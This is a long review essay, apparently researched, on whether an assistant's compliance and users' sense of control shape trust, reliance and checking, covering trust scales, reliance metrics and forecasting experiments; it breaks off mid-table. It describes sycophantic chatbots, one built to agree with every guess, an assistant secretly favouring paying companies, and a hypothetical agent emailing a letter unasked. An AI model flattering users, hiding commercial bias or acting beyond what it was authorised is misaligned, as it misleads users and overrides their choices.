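# How perceived control and compliance shape people's trust in AI assistants

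## What trust, control and compliance mean for an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and acts on them by answering a question, drafting a text or operating other software. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as one that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with what the user expects. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) study what leads people to trust these systems and whether the systems deserve that trust. People may trust an assistant because it does what they ask and makes them feel in control.

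Take a tenant whose boiler has not worked for a month. The tenant asks two assistants to draft a letter telling the landlord that no rent will come until the boiler runs again. Suppose the two are equally accurate and end up producing the same letter, word for word. The first produces it at once. The second begins with an objection, that tenants who withhold rent can risk eviction, and produces the letter only after the tenant confirms. The hypothesis is that the first assistant earns more of the tenant's trust, although nothing in the letter favours it. Spelled out, it is a chain of causes:

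the assistant complies → the user feels in control → trust rises → use rises → checking falls

Each arrow is a separate claim, and any one of them could fail while the others hold. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) followed 24 people who regularly used chatbots for emotional support, through two weeks of diaries and then interviews. For 17 of them, coming to trust the chatbot involved learning to shape its responses. One explained that specific instructions raised trust "because I've told the AI how to respond to me", which is close to a direct statement of the first half of the chain. The study gives less support to the second half. Twenty-one participants described their own control over the conversation, but most of them said they did not fully trust the answers and judged them for themselves. Eleven had come to trust the chatbot more by checking it, for instance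 against what a doctor had told them, so their checking came before their trust. All the participants were frequent users, so the study provides no evidence about people who tried a chatbot and gave up.

Some evidence supports the last arrow too. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in chatbots, a few participants let suspicious output pass because they trusted the system or doubted their own judgement. One, who knew very little about AI, would have accepted a flattering claim that they were in the top one or two per cent. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that university students who used ChatGPT more often also trusted it more. That correlation fits the arrow from trust to use, but it would also appear if use increased trust, or if each increased the other.

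### Trust and reliance

Research on trust in machines borrows much of its vocabulary from management theory. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, were writing about managers and employees. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, on the expectation that this party will do something important to the person trusting, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Three beliefs about the other party feed it:

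- Ability is skill in the domain at hand. A good analyst may deserve trust with a spreadsheet and none with an important customer.
- Benevolence is goodwill towards the person trusting, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable.

A person can have some of these qualities without the others. A mentor may be able and honest but have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then have reason to hesitate before confessing mistakes. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) still start from this definition in *TRUSTMI*, but they study whether a language model trusts its user rather than the reverse.

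The other standard definition comes from research on automation such as autopilots and plant controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, so an attitude comes a step before a willingness. The difference between the definitions matters little in practice for a user deciding whether to let an assistant send an email. Trust in an AI assistant can therefore be defined as the user's willingness to be vulnerable to what the assistant does, in the expectation that it will do the task well and in good faith.

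Reliance is the act of following the assistant's output or letting it act. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it would take more effort than it saves. An employee who has to use the company's assistant relies on it daily but may not trust it at all. A count of users or accepted suggestions is therefore weak evidence of trust unless one knows what else the users could have done.

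### Trust that fits the assistant

More trust is better only if the assistant merits it. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) describe this as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Trust in an assistant has to be calibrated for each task. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of 100 summaries right but only 60 of 100 questions about tenancy law. A user with calibrated trust accepts most of its summaries and looks up the law. A user who trusts it about 80 per cent on everything is close to its average accuracy, but trusts its summaries too little and its legal answers too much.

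Overreliance means following the assistant when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe the opposite failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. High trust by itself is neither failure, since a person who relies heavily on a very accurate assistant may be right to do so.

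The tenant's two assistants are equally accurate, so the tenant should trust their accuracy equally. If quick obedience alone makes that trust differ, the tenant is misjudging at least one of them. The tenant could reasonably have more trust in the good faith of the assistant that objected, since its warning about eviction is some sign that it was built with the tenant's interests in mind.

### What "compliance" covers

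In everyday talk, a compliant assistant might be one that carries out instructions, one that does not refuse, or one that agrees with its user's opinions. An assistant asked to write the tenant's letter could do one of these without another. It could accept the request but write to the wrong landlord, in which case it has neither refused nor carried out the instruction. It could write exactly the letter the tenant wanted and add that the tenant is mistaken about the law. Or it could praise the plan as clever and produce no letter.

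*Assistant compliance* is best used only for cases where the assistant does what the user asks without refusing or objecting. An assistant refuses when it declines all or part of the request. One that objects but goes ahead once the user confirms, as the second assistant does, has not refused, and people may well react to it differently. Compliance does not include agreeing with the user's opinions. Researchers use *sycophancy* for agreement, praise or validation that goes beyond what the facts support. Lasnier and colleagues also distinguish refusal from sycophancy, and both from distrust, because a model can answer a request in full without relying on an unverified claim by the user.

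In human-factors research, "compliance" usually means the user obeying the machine. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. An operator complies by acting when the alarm sounds, and relies on the system by taking no precautions while it is silent. When the machine is an assistant giving recommendations, "advice-taking" is a clearer name for this kind of compliance. A finding in this literature that "compliance rose with trust" is about people following alarms, and doesn't support the idea that obedient machines earn trust.

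### Felt control and actual control

Perceived control also needs to be distinguished from effective control. *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) sorts more than 100 terms from psychology and separates objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. For an AI assistant, perceived control is how far users believe they can steer, correct or stop it, and effective control is how far they actually can. Users can overestimate their control if a stop button halts the display but lets a payment go through, or underestimate it if they haven't noticed an undo function.

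Compliance can easily strengthen a user's feeling of control. Each time an assistant carries out a request, the user sees the intended result follow the instruction. The user learns that this instruction worked, but very little about whether the assistant would stop if told to halfway through a long task. The second assistant in the tenant's case arguably gave greater effective control, since it added a point at which the tenant could change course with better information. The tenant may still have felt less in control, and an objection can also provoke reactance, the irritation people show when they sense a threat to their freedom.

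*Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on building an assistant for civil rights archives, lists a lack of direct control among the weaknesses of chatbots based on large language models, and treats sycophancy as a symptom of that lack. A user may take constant agreement as a sign that they are in control, when the agreement is partly a result of the model's training.

### Whether control produces trust or replaces it

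Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust complicates the chain. It applies whether or not one can monitor or control the other party, but complete control leaves little to be vulnerable about. People can then cooperate without trust. In one of their examples, an employee works smoothly with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. They argue that a strong system of control can even inhibit trust, since people may attribute good behaviour to the control and so learn little about the person. According to Lee and See, trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation becomes impractical.

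So control might be a substitute for trust. In the 1995 model, a person takes a risk on someone when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. Being able to steer an assistant could raise trust, or it could lower the perceived risk without changing trust. Users hand over more work in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at use can't tell which happened.

The two accounts do part company elsewhere:

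- If control produces trust, users should go on delegating for a while after the controls disappear, and should check less even while they have them.
- If control replaces trust, delegation should drop when the controls go. Checking should persist, because checking is part of what made the arrangement feel safe.

Participants in the study by Volpato and colleagues seem closer to the second pattern, at least by their own account. They valued being able to shape the responses and kept judging the answers. Mayer and colleagues likewise treat monitoring as not taking the risk that trust would allow.

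The first account has some merit, though. In the model, good outcomes improve a person's view of the other party and so raise trust next time. A user who can easily undo mistakes will try things that would otherwise seem too risky, and will see how they turn out. This seems a sound way to learn about an assistant's ability, but a worse way to learn about its benevolence or integrity if users attribute its good behaviour to their own control. Do users make that attribution? Mayer and colleagues left open how far cooperation between people leads to trust when it has external causes. If users of assistants instead take obedience as a sign of good character, control would lead to trust, but through a mistaken inference.

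### Competence, alignment and what obedience reveals

Some philosophers think it is confused to talk about an assistant's character. They argue that people can rely on machines but cannot properly trust them, because machines have no motives or commitments. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) grant that assistants lack these inner states. They reply that people still experience the relationship as trust, that assistants are too unpredictable for the relationship to be only reliance, and that some of the trust is really in the developer. The last point seems the most useful, because companies, unlike assistants, have motives.

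They then divide the user's expectations into trust in competence and trust in alignment, and a user can be right about one but wrong about the other. Trust in competence is the belief that the assistant or its developer has the skills to do what it is supposed to do. Trust in alignment is the belief that the assistant or its developer is appropriately aligned with the user's values and interests, and it covers both benevolence and integrity from the older model.

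Obedience is weak evidence of competence because an assistant can accept a task without being able to do it properly. Manzini and colleagues point out that conversational systems tend to produce believable text even when it is false, and that users who lack expertise in a subject, such as managing their finances, may be unable to challenge it. Gabriel and colleagues warn that more autonomous assistants have more room to cause accidents when a request is badly specified or misread. An assistant that starts at once on an ambiguous instruction looks more capable than one that stops to clarify, but it may be about to do the wrong thing.

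Compliance is even weaker evidence of alignment. Manzini and colleagues describe an assistant that books holidays for a user who thinks of it as a trusted friend. It books the flights and hotels as asked, but it is designed to be more likely to choose companies that have paid for access to the user, so the user's interests come second. Developers also have a commercial reason to build agreeable products whether or not they care about the people using them. Gabriel and colleagues hold that a well-aligned assistant must serve the needs of users, developers and society, so an assistant that complies when its user asks for help defrauding a neighbour is badly aligned.

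An observation supports a belief to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose a trustworthy assistant carries out 95 of 100 everyday requests without objecting, and an untrustworthy one carries out all 100. Seeing an assistant carry out one request without objecting should then lower the odds that it is trustworthy, but only slightly, multiplying them by 0.95. These figures are invented, but the odds will change similarly little whenever good and bad assistants both do nearly everything people ask.

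Obedience is some evidence that an assistant can be trusted. One that keeps ignoring plain instructions is incompetent or worse, and users are right to trust it less. Obedience to *limits* is stronger evidence than obedience to requests, particularly for agents, which are assistants that act in other software. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using such an agent, links the quality of its output to ability and its respect for what users have authorised to integrity, and notes that an agent may show one without the other. An assistant that drafts the tenant's letter instantly, then emails it to the landlord without being told to, has shown ability but not integrity.

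## How trust, perceived control and reliance are measured

To test the chain from compliance to reduced checking, experimenters can set whether the assistant complies, but they must measure at least four things: how much control users felt, how much they trusted the assistant, how much they relied on it and how often they checked its work. Perceived control and trust are states of mind, so researchers mostly ask users about them. Researchers can record reliance and checking directly because they are behaviour, though these records and users' answers often give different results.

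### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, in 2000, two decades before today's chatbots. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". To get a single score, researchers subtract each unfavourable rating from 8 and average all 12. A user who gives every favourable statement a 5 and every unfavourable one a 2 scores (7 × 5 + 5 × 6) / 12, or about 5.4.

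McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether the scale works for AI. In two studies, 540 people read short stories about systems such as a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. In one version, the assistant listed the best plans first. In another, companies had paid for the top places and nobody told the user. Readers trusted the better-behaved system more in every comparison, by at least one and a half standard deviations. But these contrasts were stark, and the scale might not detect the smaller difference between the tenant's two assistants, one of which objected before writing the same letter.

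Twelve ratings are too many to collect repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues also built a version with three statements about whether the user feels confident in the assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. This version separated good systems from bad ones about as well as the full scale. None of the three mentions integrity, because the integrity items performed worse statistically. Scores still fell sharply when the assistant in the story favoured paying companies, but researchers can't tell from a low score whether users doubted the assistant's competence or its alignment with their interests.

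Researchers disagree about whether the 12 ratings should give one score or two. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, each behaving well in one video and badly in another. A model with trust and distrust as separate attitudes fitted the ratings better than one with them as opposite ends of a single dimension, though it did not fit well on every index. The two scores still correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted a system more usually distrusted it less. McGrath and colleagues found the same split but could not rule out that it comes from the negative wording of the distrust statements, and they kept the single score. Reporting both scores seems safer, because a user may well be confident in an assistant's drafts but suspicious of the company behind it, and an average would hide this.

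Other scales are designed to separate what people think of an assistant from how they feel about it. In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024) distinguish cognitive trust, a judgement that the assistant is competent and dependable, from affective trust, a feeling that it cares. People rate the assistant on 27 pairs of opposite adjectives by marking where it falls between the two. For example, "unreliable – reliable" measures cognitive trust, and "apathetic – empathetic" measures affective trust.

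Affective and cognitive trust are hard to separate in practice, and the two parts correlated at 0.78 when Shang and colleagues developed the scale. In a follow-up, 44 people read conversations in which a lonely user asked a chatbot for help. ChatGPT generated a warmer and a colder version of the chatbot's replies. The warmer chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale and 0.80 points higher on the cognitive one, so people can apparently mistake a pleasant manner for competence. A later experiment with 168 people suggests that this effect has a limit, since warmth did little for overall trust when the chatbot already seemed competent.

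Another affective pair is "judgemental – open-minded". An assistant that warns the tenant about eviction could score lower on this item just for objecting, regardless of what the tenant now expects of it. Researchers studying refusals should probably look at such items separately before concluding that trust has fallen.

Questionnaire answers also don't separate easily into ability, benevolence and integrity, the three beliefs in Mayer and colleagues' model. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, started from these three, but their respondents' answers fell into only two groups, "functionality trust" and "human-like trust", the second of which merged benevolence with integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tried the three-part version again with the same questionnaire and found that benevolence and integrity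 correlated at 0.966. Either people see no difference between an AI that means well and one that has principles, or the questionnaire's statements don't measure that difference.

Many researchers use no established scale. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on robots, 26.5 per cent of the articles relied on questions the researchers had made up and 20.6 per cent used validated tools. Researchers who use an established scale often reword it, and Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so. Single questions are also common. Shang and colleagues used one as a benchmark, which began "how much do you trust this AI assistant". A single question is quick, but one person may take "trust" to mean accuracy and another privacy, and researchers can't tell which from the answer. *Metrics for Explainable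 AI* (2018) describes a scale with two questions, whether people trust a system and whether they are prepared to rely on it, which at least separates the attitude from the intention.

Most of these instruments also barely cover what an assistant may do on its own. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) argues that many scales leave out the autonomy and interactivity of generative AI. None of Jian and colleagues' 12 statements, for instance, covers whether the system would stop when told to.

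### Questions about control and agency

No questionnaire for perceived control seems to be as well established as Jian and colleagues' is for trust. Researchers tend to write their own items or borrow them from work on the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Suitable items would be "I could change what the assistant was doing", "I could undo its mistakes" and "It would have stopped if I had told it to". "The assistant did what I wanted" is much less suitable because it mostly measures satisfaction. It also nearly restates what an experiment on compliance varies, so the experiment would find almost by definition that compliance raises "control".

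Users blur this distinction. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, had eight people try a tool that shows how an AI has interpreted a request before it produces an image, story or video. Participants rated their agency, control, ownership and authorship from 1 (diminished) through 3 (unchanged) to 5 (augmented). Asked what a sense of agency meant to them, one participant mentioned having the AI "reliably follow my instructions", which is close to a definition of assistant compliance. Another wanted to express thoughts "without friction" and to feel heard, which could also describe a pleasant conversation in which the user controls nothing.

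One participant said that agency, ownership and control felt similar, with authorship perhaps the exception. The average ratings only partly match this. Agency (4.09) and control (3.89) were close, but ownership was lower (3.22) and authorship was lowest (2.75). The sample was eight people, all from the researchers' own institution, which is enough to form hypotheses but hardly enough to test them.

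Laboratory psychologists usually ask about agency more narrowly. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014), participants pressed keys that set off tones and then answered "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?" on a nine-point scale. This question measures whether people feel they caused something, which is different from feeling in control of it. Someone who tells an assistant to send an email can be certain that they caused it to be sent and that nobody can now recall it. Agency ratings could therefore stay high while perceived control is low.

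### Intentional binding

People barely notice the feeling of agency while they act, as *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* points out, and this makes it hard to report. Psychologists have therefore looked for indirect signs. The best known is intentional binding, in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time than they really are. Dewey and Knoblich measured it like this:

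1. The participant presses a key at a moment of their own choosing, and a tone follows after 200, 400 or 1,200 milliseconds.
2. The participant holds down the space bar for as long as the gap seemed to last.
3. In other rounds the participant only listens. The computer plays two tones with the same gaps between them, and the participant reproduces those gaps too.
4. The researcher subtracts the estimates made after key presses from the estimates made after listening.

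In an invented example, a participant reproduces a 400-millisecond gap as 310 milliseconds after pressing the key and as 370 after only listening. The binding effect is the difference, 60 milliseconds. The comparison is needed because people misjudge short gaps anyway, so the 310 alone would mix that general error with the effect of acting.

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes an older procedure that uses a clock whose hand goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds. Participants report where the hand was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. Researchers compare these reports with reports from rounds in which the press has no effect or the tone comes by itself. When binding occurs, the press seems later and the tone seems earlier than in those rounds.

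Researchers disagree about whether any of this measures agency. As supporting evidence, *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* summarises a substantial body of research showing that binding typically appears when an outcome follows a voluntary action, but not when something else moves the person's hand. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that those experiments had methodological flaws, and that newer ones found comparable binding without any intended action. In one, binding appeared when people merely watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a key. On this view, the brain perceives any two events that it takes to be cause and effect as closer together in time, and a person's own actions are just a common example.

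If binding tracked agency, people with stronger binding should report more agency. Dewey and Knoblich tested 78 people and found a clear binding effect on average but no significant correlation with the agency ratings. This isn't decisive, because it was fairly obvious that the key produced the tone, so ratings may have clustered near the top of the scale and varied too little to show a correlation. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports a result that is harder to square with binding as a measure of agency. Binding fell as participants learned, although people who perform better usually report more agency.

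*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the case of an assistant. Participants steered a cursor to a virtual button through a motorised arm, either alone, jointly with a computer or jointly with another person. Binding was no stronger with a human partner than in the other conditions. In human pairs, participants who reported more agency showed stronger binding, but this relationship did not appear with the computer. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the movement.

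Binding is a poor choice for studying chatbots. It does not track reported agency in the one comparison with a machine partner. It is also measured over short delays (Dewey and Knoblich mention reports of binding at up to four seconds), while an assistant may spend minutes on a task. Ratings have faults too, but they can refer directly to what the researcher wants to measure.

### Weight of advice and reliance rates

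When advice is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves someone. Suppose a user guesses that a repair will cost £100, the assistant says £160, and the user settles on £145. The *weight of advice* is

(final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (145 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 45 / 60 = 0.75

So the user moved three quarters of the way to the assistant's figure. Zero means that the user ignored the advice, and 1 means that the user adopted it completely. (A review of reliance measures by Raees and Papangelis (2026), *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, prints the fraction upside down in its appendix, which would give 1.33 here.)

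If the assistant had also said £100, matching the user's first guess, the denominator would be zero and weight of advice would be undefined. This is a problem for research on sycophancy, because an assistant that echoes its user's guess produces these cases. The measure also can't show whether the user was wise to change their estimate, since adopting a correct figure gets the same score as adopting a wrong one.

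Overreliance and underreliance rates bring in correctness. The overreliance rate is the share of the assistant's wrong answers that the user follows, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. Take 100 decisions in which the assistant is right on 80 and the user follows it every time:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User follows | 80 | 20 | 100 |
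| User rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A user who follows all 100 of an assistant's answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, has an overreliance rate of 20/20, or 100 per cent, and an underreliance rate of 0/80, or zero. This user makes 80 correct decisions. A more discerning user who follows 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones has an overreliance rate of 8/20, or 40 per cent, and an underreliance rate of 8/80, or 10 per cent. If each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one, so the discerning user makes 72 + 12 = 84 correct decisions.

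Studies use different denominators to calculate overreliance. If an assistant makes 20 mistakes in 100 decisions and the user accepts them all, the rate is 100 per cent when divided by the number of mistakes but only 20 per cent when divided by all decisions. Raees and Papangelis instead divide by the number of decisions on which the user and assistant initially disagreed. One can't compare rates across studies without checking which denominator each uses.

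The table also doesn't account for people who agree with an assistant because they already had the same idea. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants answer alone, see the advice, then answer again. This design allows the more exact measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the user switched, out of those where the user was wrong at first and the assistant was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the user kept their answer, out of those where the user was right at first and the assistant was wrong.

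Suppose the user who always follows the assistant would, alone, have answered correctly 55 of the 80 questions the assistant gets right and 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. Following the assistant corrects all 25 of the user's errors among the 80, so relative AI reliance is 100 per cent. The user also loses all 12 correct answers among the 20, so relative self-reliance is zero. Overall accuracy rises from 67 to 80 per cent. If a study reported only accuracy, this user would look successful, which would be fair for some purposes, but the results would not show that the user catches none of the assistant's mistakes.

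People rarely write down their own answer before consulting a chatbot. Requiring them to do so in a study probably makes them think harder, so they may rely on the chatbot less in the laboratory than at home.

Researchers need to measure checking separately, such as by recording how often users open a cited source before they accept an answer. This is because a person who verifies all 80 correct answers before following them looks the same in the table as someone who follows them all without reading them.

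### Games and delegation

Some behavioural measures are designed to capture trust directly. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants received 100 points, convertible into money, and decided how many to send to an AI. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI chose how many to return. Someone who sends 40 keeps 60, the AI receives 120, and if it returns 50 the participant ends up with 110. The number of points sent is the measure of trust. The game captures vulnerability well, because the AI doesn't have to return anything and participants knew that it aimed to maximise its own points. However, it hardly measures trust in the AI's competence, and a taste for gambling would also lead participants to send more points.

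A natural measure of trust in an agent is how much users let it do. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, distinguish an agent that only prepares material, one that suggests a change for review and one that makes the change without asking. Their example is a software developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but reviews its changes to the application. If, after repeated errors, the developer starts reviewing the test edits too, trust has probably fallen. Oh and colleagues caution that such choices also depend on the task and the user's preferences. Approval rates for an agent's actions are also ambiguous, since a user may approve an action because they trust the agent or because the action is easy to undo.

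### Mediation analysis

Many studies in this area claim to show more than that compliance raises trust. They claim that it does so *through* something else, such as perceived control. The usual tool is mediation analysis. Suppose experimenters randomly assign 200 people to an assistant that complies at once or one that objects first, and then measure perceived control and trust on seven-point scales. The analysis estimates two slopes:

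- Slope *a* is the effect of the assistant on perceived control. Say that people with the compliant assistant feel 0.8 points more in control.
- Slope *b* is the relation between control and trust among people who had the same assistant. Say that each extra point of control goes with 0.5 points more trust.

The indirect effect is the product, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points of trust. If compliance raises trust by 0.5 points in total, the remaining 0.1 is the direct effect, which doesn't run through perceived control.

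Researchers usually bootstrap the 0.4 to see how uncertain it is. A computer draws 200 people at random from the 200 participants, putting each one back after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates *a* × *b* for this sample and repeats the process, often 5,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, for example by running from 0.2 to 0.65, the researchers report a significant indirect effect. They bootstrap because the product of two estimates tends to have a lopsided distribution, which the standard symmetrical interval would misrepresent.

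The weak point is slope *b*. Random assignment makes *a* a causal effect, but nobody assigned people to feel more or less in control. Anything that raises both control and trust will inflate *b*. Suppose that perceived control has *no* effect on trust whatsoever, and that the following is true instead:

control = 0.8 × compliance + mood + chance

trust = 0.5 × compliance + mood + other chance influences

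Here compliance is 1 or 0, and people in a good mood rate everything higher. If mood and the chance influences on control are independent and vary equally, mood accounts for half of the variation in control among people with the same assistant, and the estimate of slope *b* is 0.5. The analysis then gives an indirect effect of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and a direct effect of 0.1, as before. With enough participants, the bootstrap interval would also exclude zero, because it accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the model.

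Trusting the assistant more could also make people feel more in control. Measuring control before trust helps a little to rule this out, but mood could still affect both ratings. A better test varies control separately, for instance by giving half of the users a working undo button while the assistant behaves identically for everyone. The button might still lower perceived risk as well as raise the feeling of control, so one experiment is unlikely to establish whether feeling in control itself increases trust.

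Choung and colleagues surveyed college students about voice assistants and found that trust was linked to the intention to use them through perceived usefulness and attitude. The study didn't assign students to different conditions, so even the link between trust and usefulness is only a correlation, and students may have come to trust assistants they already found useful. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) experimentally varied how warm a chatbot was and how far it tailored its answers. Participants who thought the chatbot competent relied on it somewhat more (standardised slope 0.21), but there was no evidence that trust carried the effect of warmth or tailoring to reliance. Such an indirect effect requires both that warmth or tailoring affect trust and that trust affect reliance, so evidence for only one of these links is not enough.

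### When people say one thing and do another

In McGrath and colleagues' studies, statistical models that included trust scores explained between 70 and 88 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to use the system. These figures are weaker evidence that trust leads to use than they seem, because the same people rated their trust and their intentions minutes apart, about an assistant they had only read about. The measures also overlap, since a statement like "I would follow the system's recommendation" is close to a statement of trust. McGrath and colleagues call for tests with actual behaviour.

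Tests that compare reported trust with behaviour give much weaker results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared a trust questionnaire with how often participants followed an AI's advice. The correlation was 0.43, so trust explained about 18 per cent of the variation. But when participants were grouped by the kind of explanation they saw, if any, the correlation within each group was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), though the middle figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This can happen if the groups that trusted the AI more on average also followed it more, while the more trusting individuals within each group followed it less. The pattern is hard to interpret, but it means that the overall correlation does not show how a given user's trust relates to that user's behaviour.

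People can also rely heavily on something they distrust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, in one case because it was the only option at two in the morning.

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) seems to show the same thing even more clearly. In this experiment, participants answered factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died, with a chatbot built to agree with whatever they said. Among those who never saw the correct answers, 16 used the chatbot and went along with it on all three questions, although they had to use it only for the first. Fifteen of the 16 then said its answers were not reliable or accurate.

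The measure partly explains this apparent reliance without trust. Carro counted participants as trusting the chatbot if they asked it the question and then gave its answer. The chatbot endorsed whatever they had guessed, so they could follow it by sticking to their own guess. The rules also barred them from looking anything up elsewhere. Following an assistant is better evidence of trust when it means giving something up, and these participants gave up very little.

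*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about using generative AI, recommends keeping scores for trust, reliance and dependency separate. It describes a newer questionnaire on how people use AI to solve problems, with separate scores for reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. These scores are closer to a measure of behaviour than a trust score is, but they are still self-reported, and people who accept answers without thinking may not notice that they do.

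*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviewed research on trust in humanlike agents and found 46 studies that used only self-reports and seven that measured behaviour. In five of those seven, participants responded to pictures or hypothetical scenarios rather than a working agent. Research on AI advice measures behaviour more often, but 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review recruited laypeople or online workers, and about a third simulated the AI. Participants who are paid a small flat fee to classify hotel reviews, for example, have little reason to check the AI's advice.

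Most of these studies are also short. Scharowski and colleagues' participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, and Carro's in under 30, which Carro suggests may be too little time for trust to form. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow reliance as it develops, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) repeats an earlier complaint about the lack of longer, high-stakes studies. Volpato and colleagues' two-week diary study is an exception. If people start checking an assistant's answers less only after weeks of good results, a half-hour experiment would miss the change.

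## Why people accept systems they can adjust

People can feel in control of a machine because it obeys them or because they can change what it produces. Researchers began testing the effect of such changes years before ChatGPT, mostly with statistical models that forecast things like exam results. These models cannot refuse or object, so the experiments test how control affects trust and use, but not how compliance affects the feeling of control. Many also measure behaviour by letting people choose whether their pay will depend on the model.

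### Algorithm aversion

Statistical models usually forecast better than people do, but many people who could use them don't. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31 per cent used such models to make predictions. In a 2015 experiment by the same researchers, people chose between a model's forecasts and a human's. Most chose the model if they knew nothing about its record. Those who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose the human, even when they had also seen the model forecast better than the human. The researchers called this reluctance *algorithm aversion*.

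The term "algorithm aversion" suggests a general dislike of machines, which the 2015 experiment did not show. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that other researchers often cite the experiment as if it did. They found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from people. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, had 841 people compare algorithms with human decision-makers for financial and romantic decisions, and found little sign that people are averse to algorithms by default. Participants weighed how much say they would keep against how good the outcome would be, and how much each mattered depended on the decision. Schaap and colleagues also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela among the work that casts doubt on a default aversion.

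People still reject a lot of good advice. In an aeroplane-identification task for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public rejected correct advice at a rate of 45.1 per cent, and a sample from the US Military Academy did so at a rate of 44.4 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The researchers count every such rejection as algorithm aversion, but people can also reject good advice because they are sure of their own answer.

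Lack of perceived control may be one reason people are reluctant to use algorithms. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a review by Burton and colleagues that lists it as one of five causes, along with false expectations and a lack of incentives. If that is right, giving people some control should make them more willing to use a model they know is imperfect.

### The forecasting experiments

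Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in three studies. In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers offered them a statistical model and told them, truthfully, that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

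Most participants then had to decide, before seeing any of the model's forecasts, whether to base their bonus on the model or on their own estimates alone. If they chose the model, some could not change its forecasts, some could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and some could completely overrule 10 of the 20. The remaining group did not have to choose and saw every forecast, using it as much as they liked.

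The second study repeated the task online with 816 people and varied the size of the permitted adjustment. The share who chose the model was as follows:

| What people could change | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Each forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
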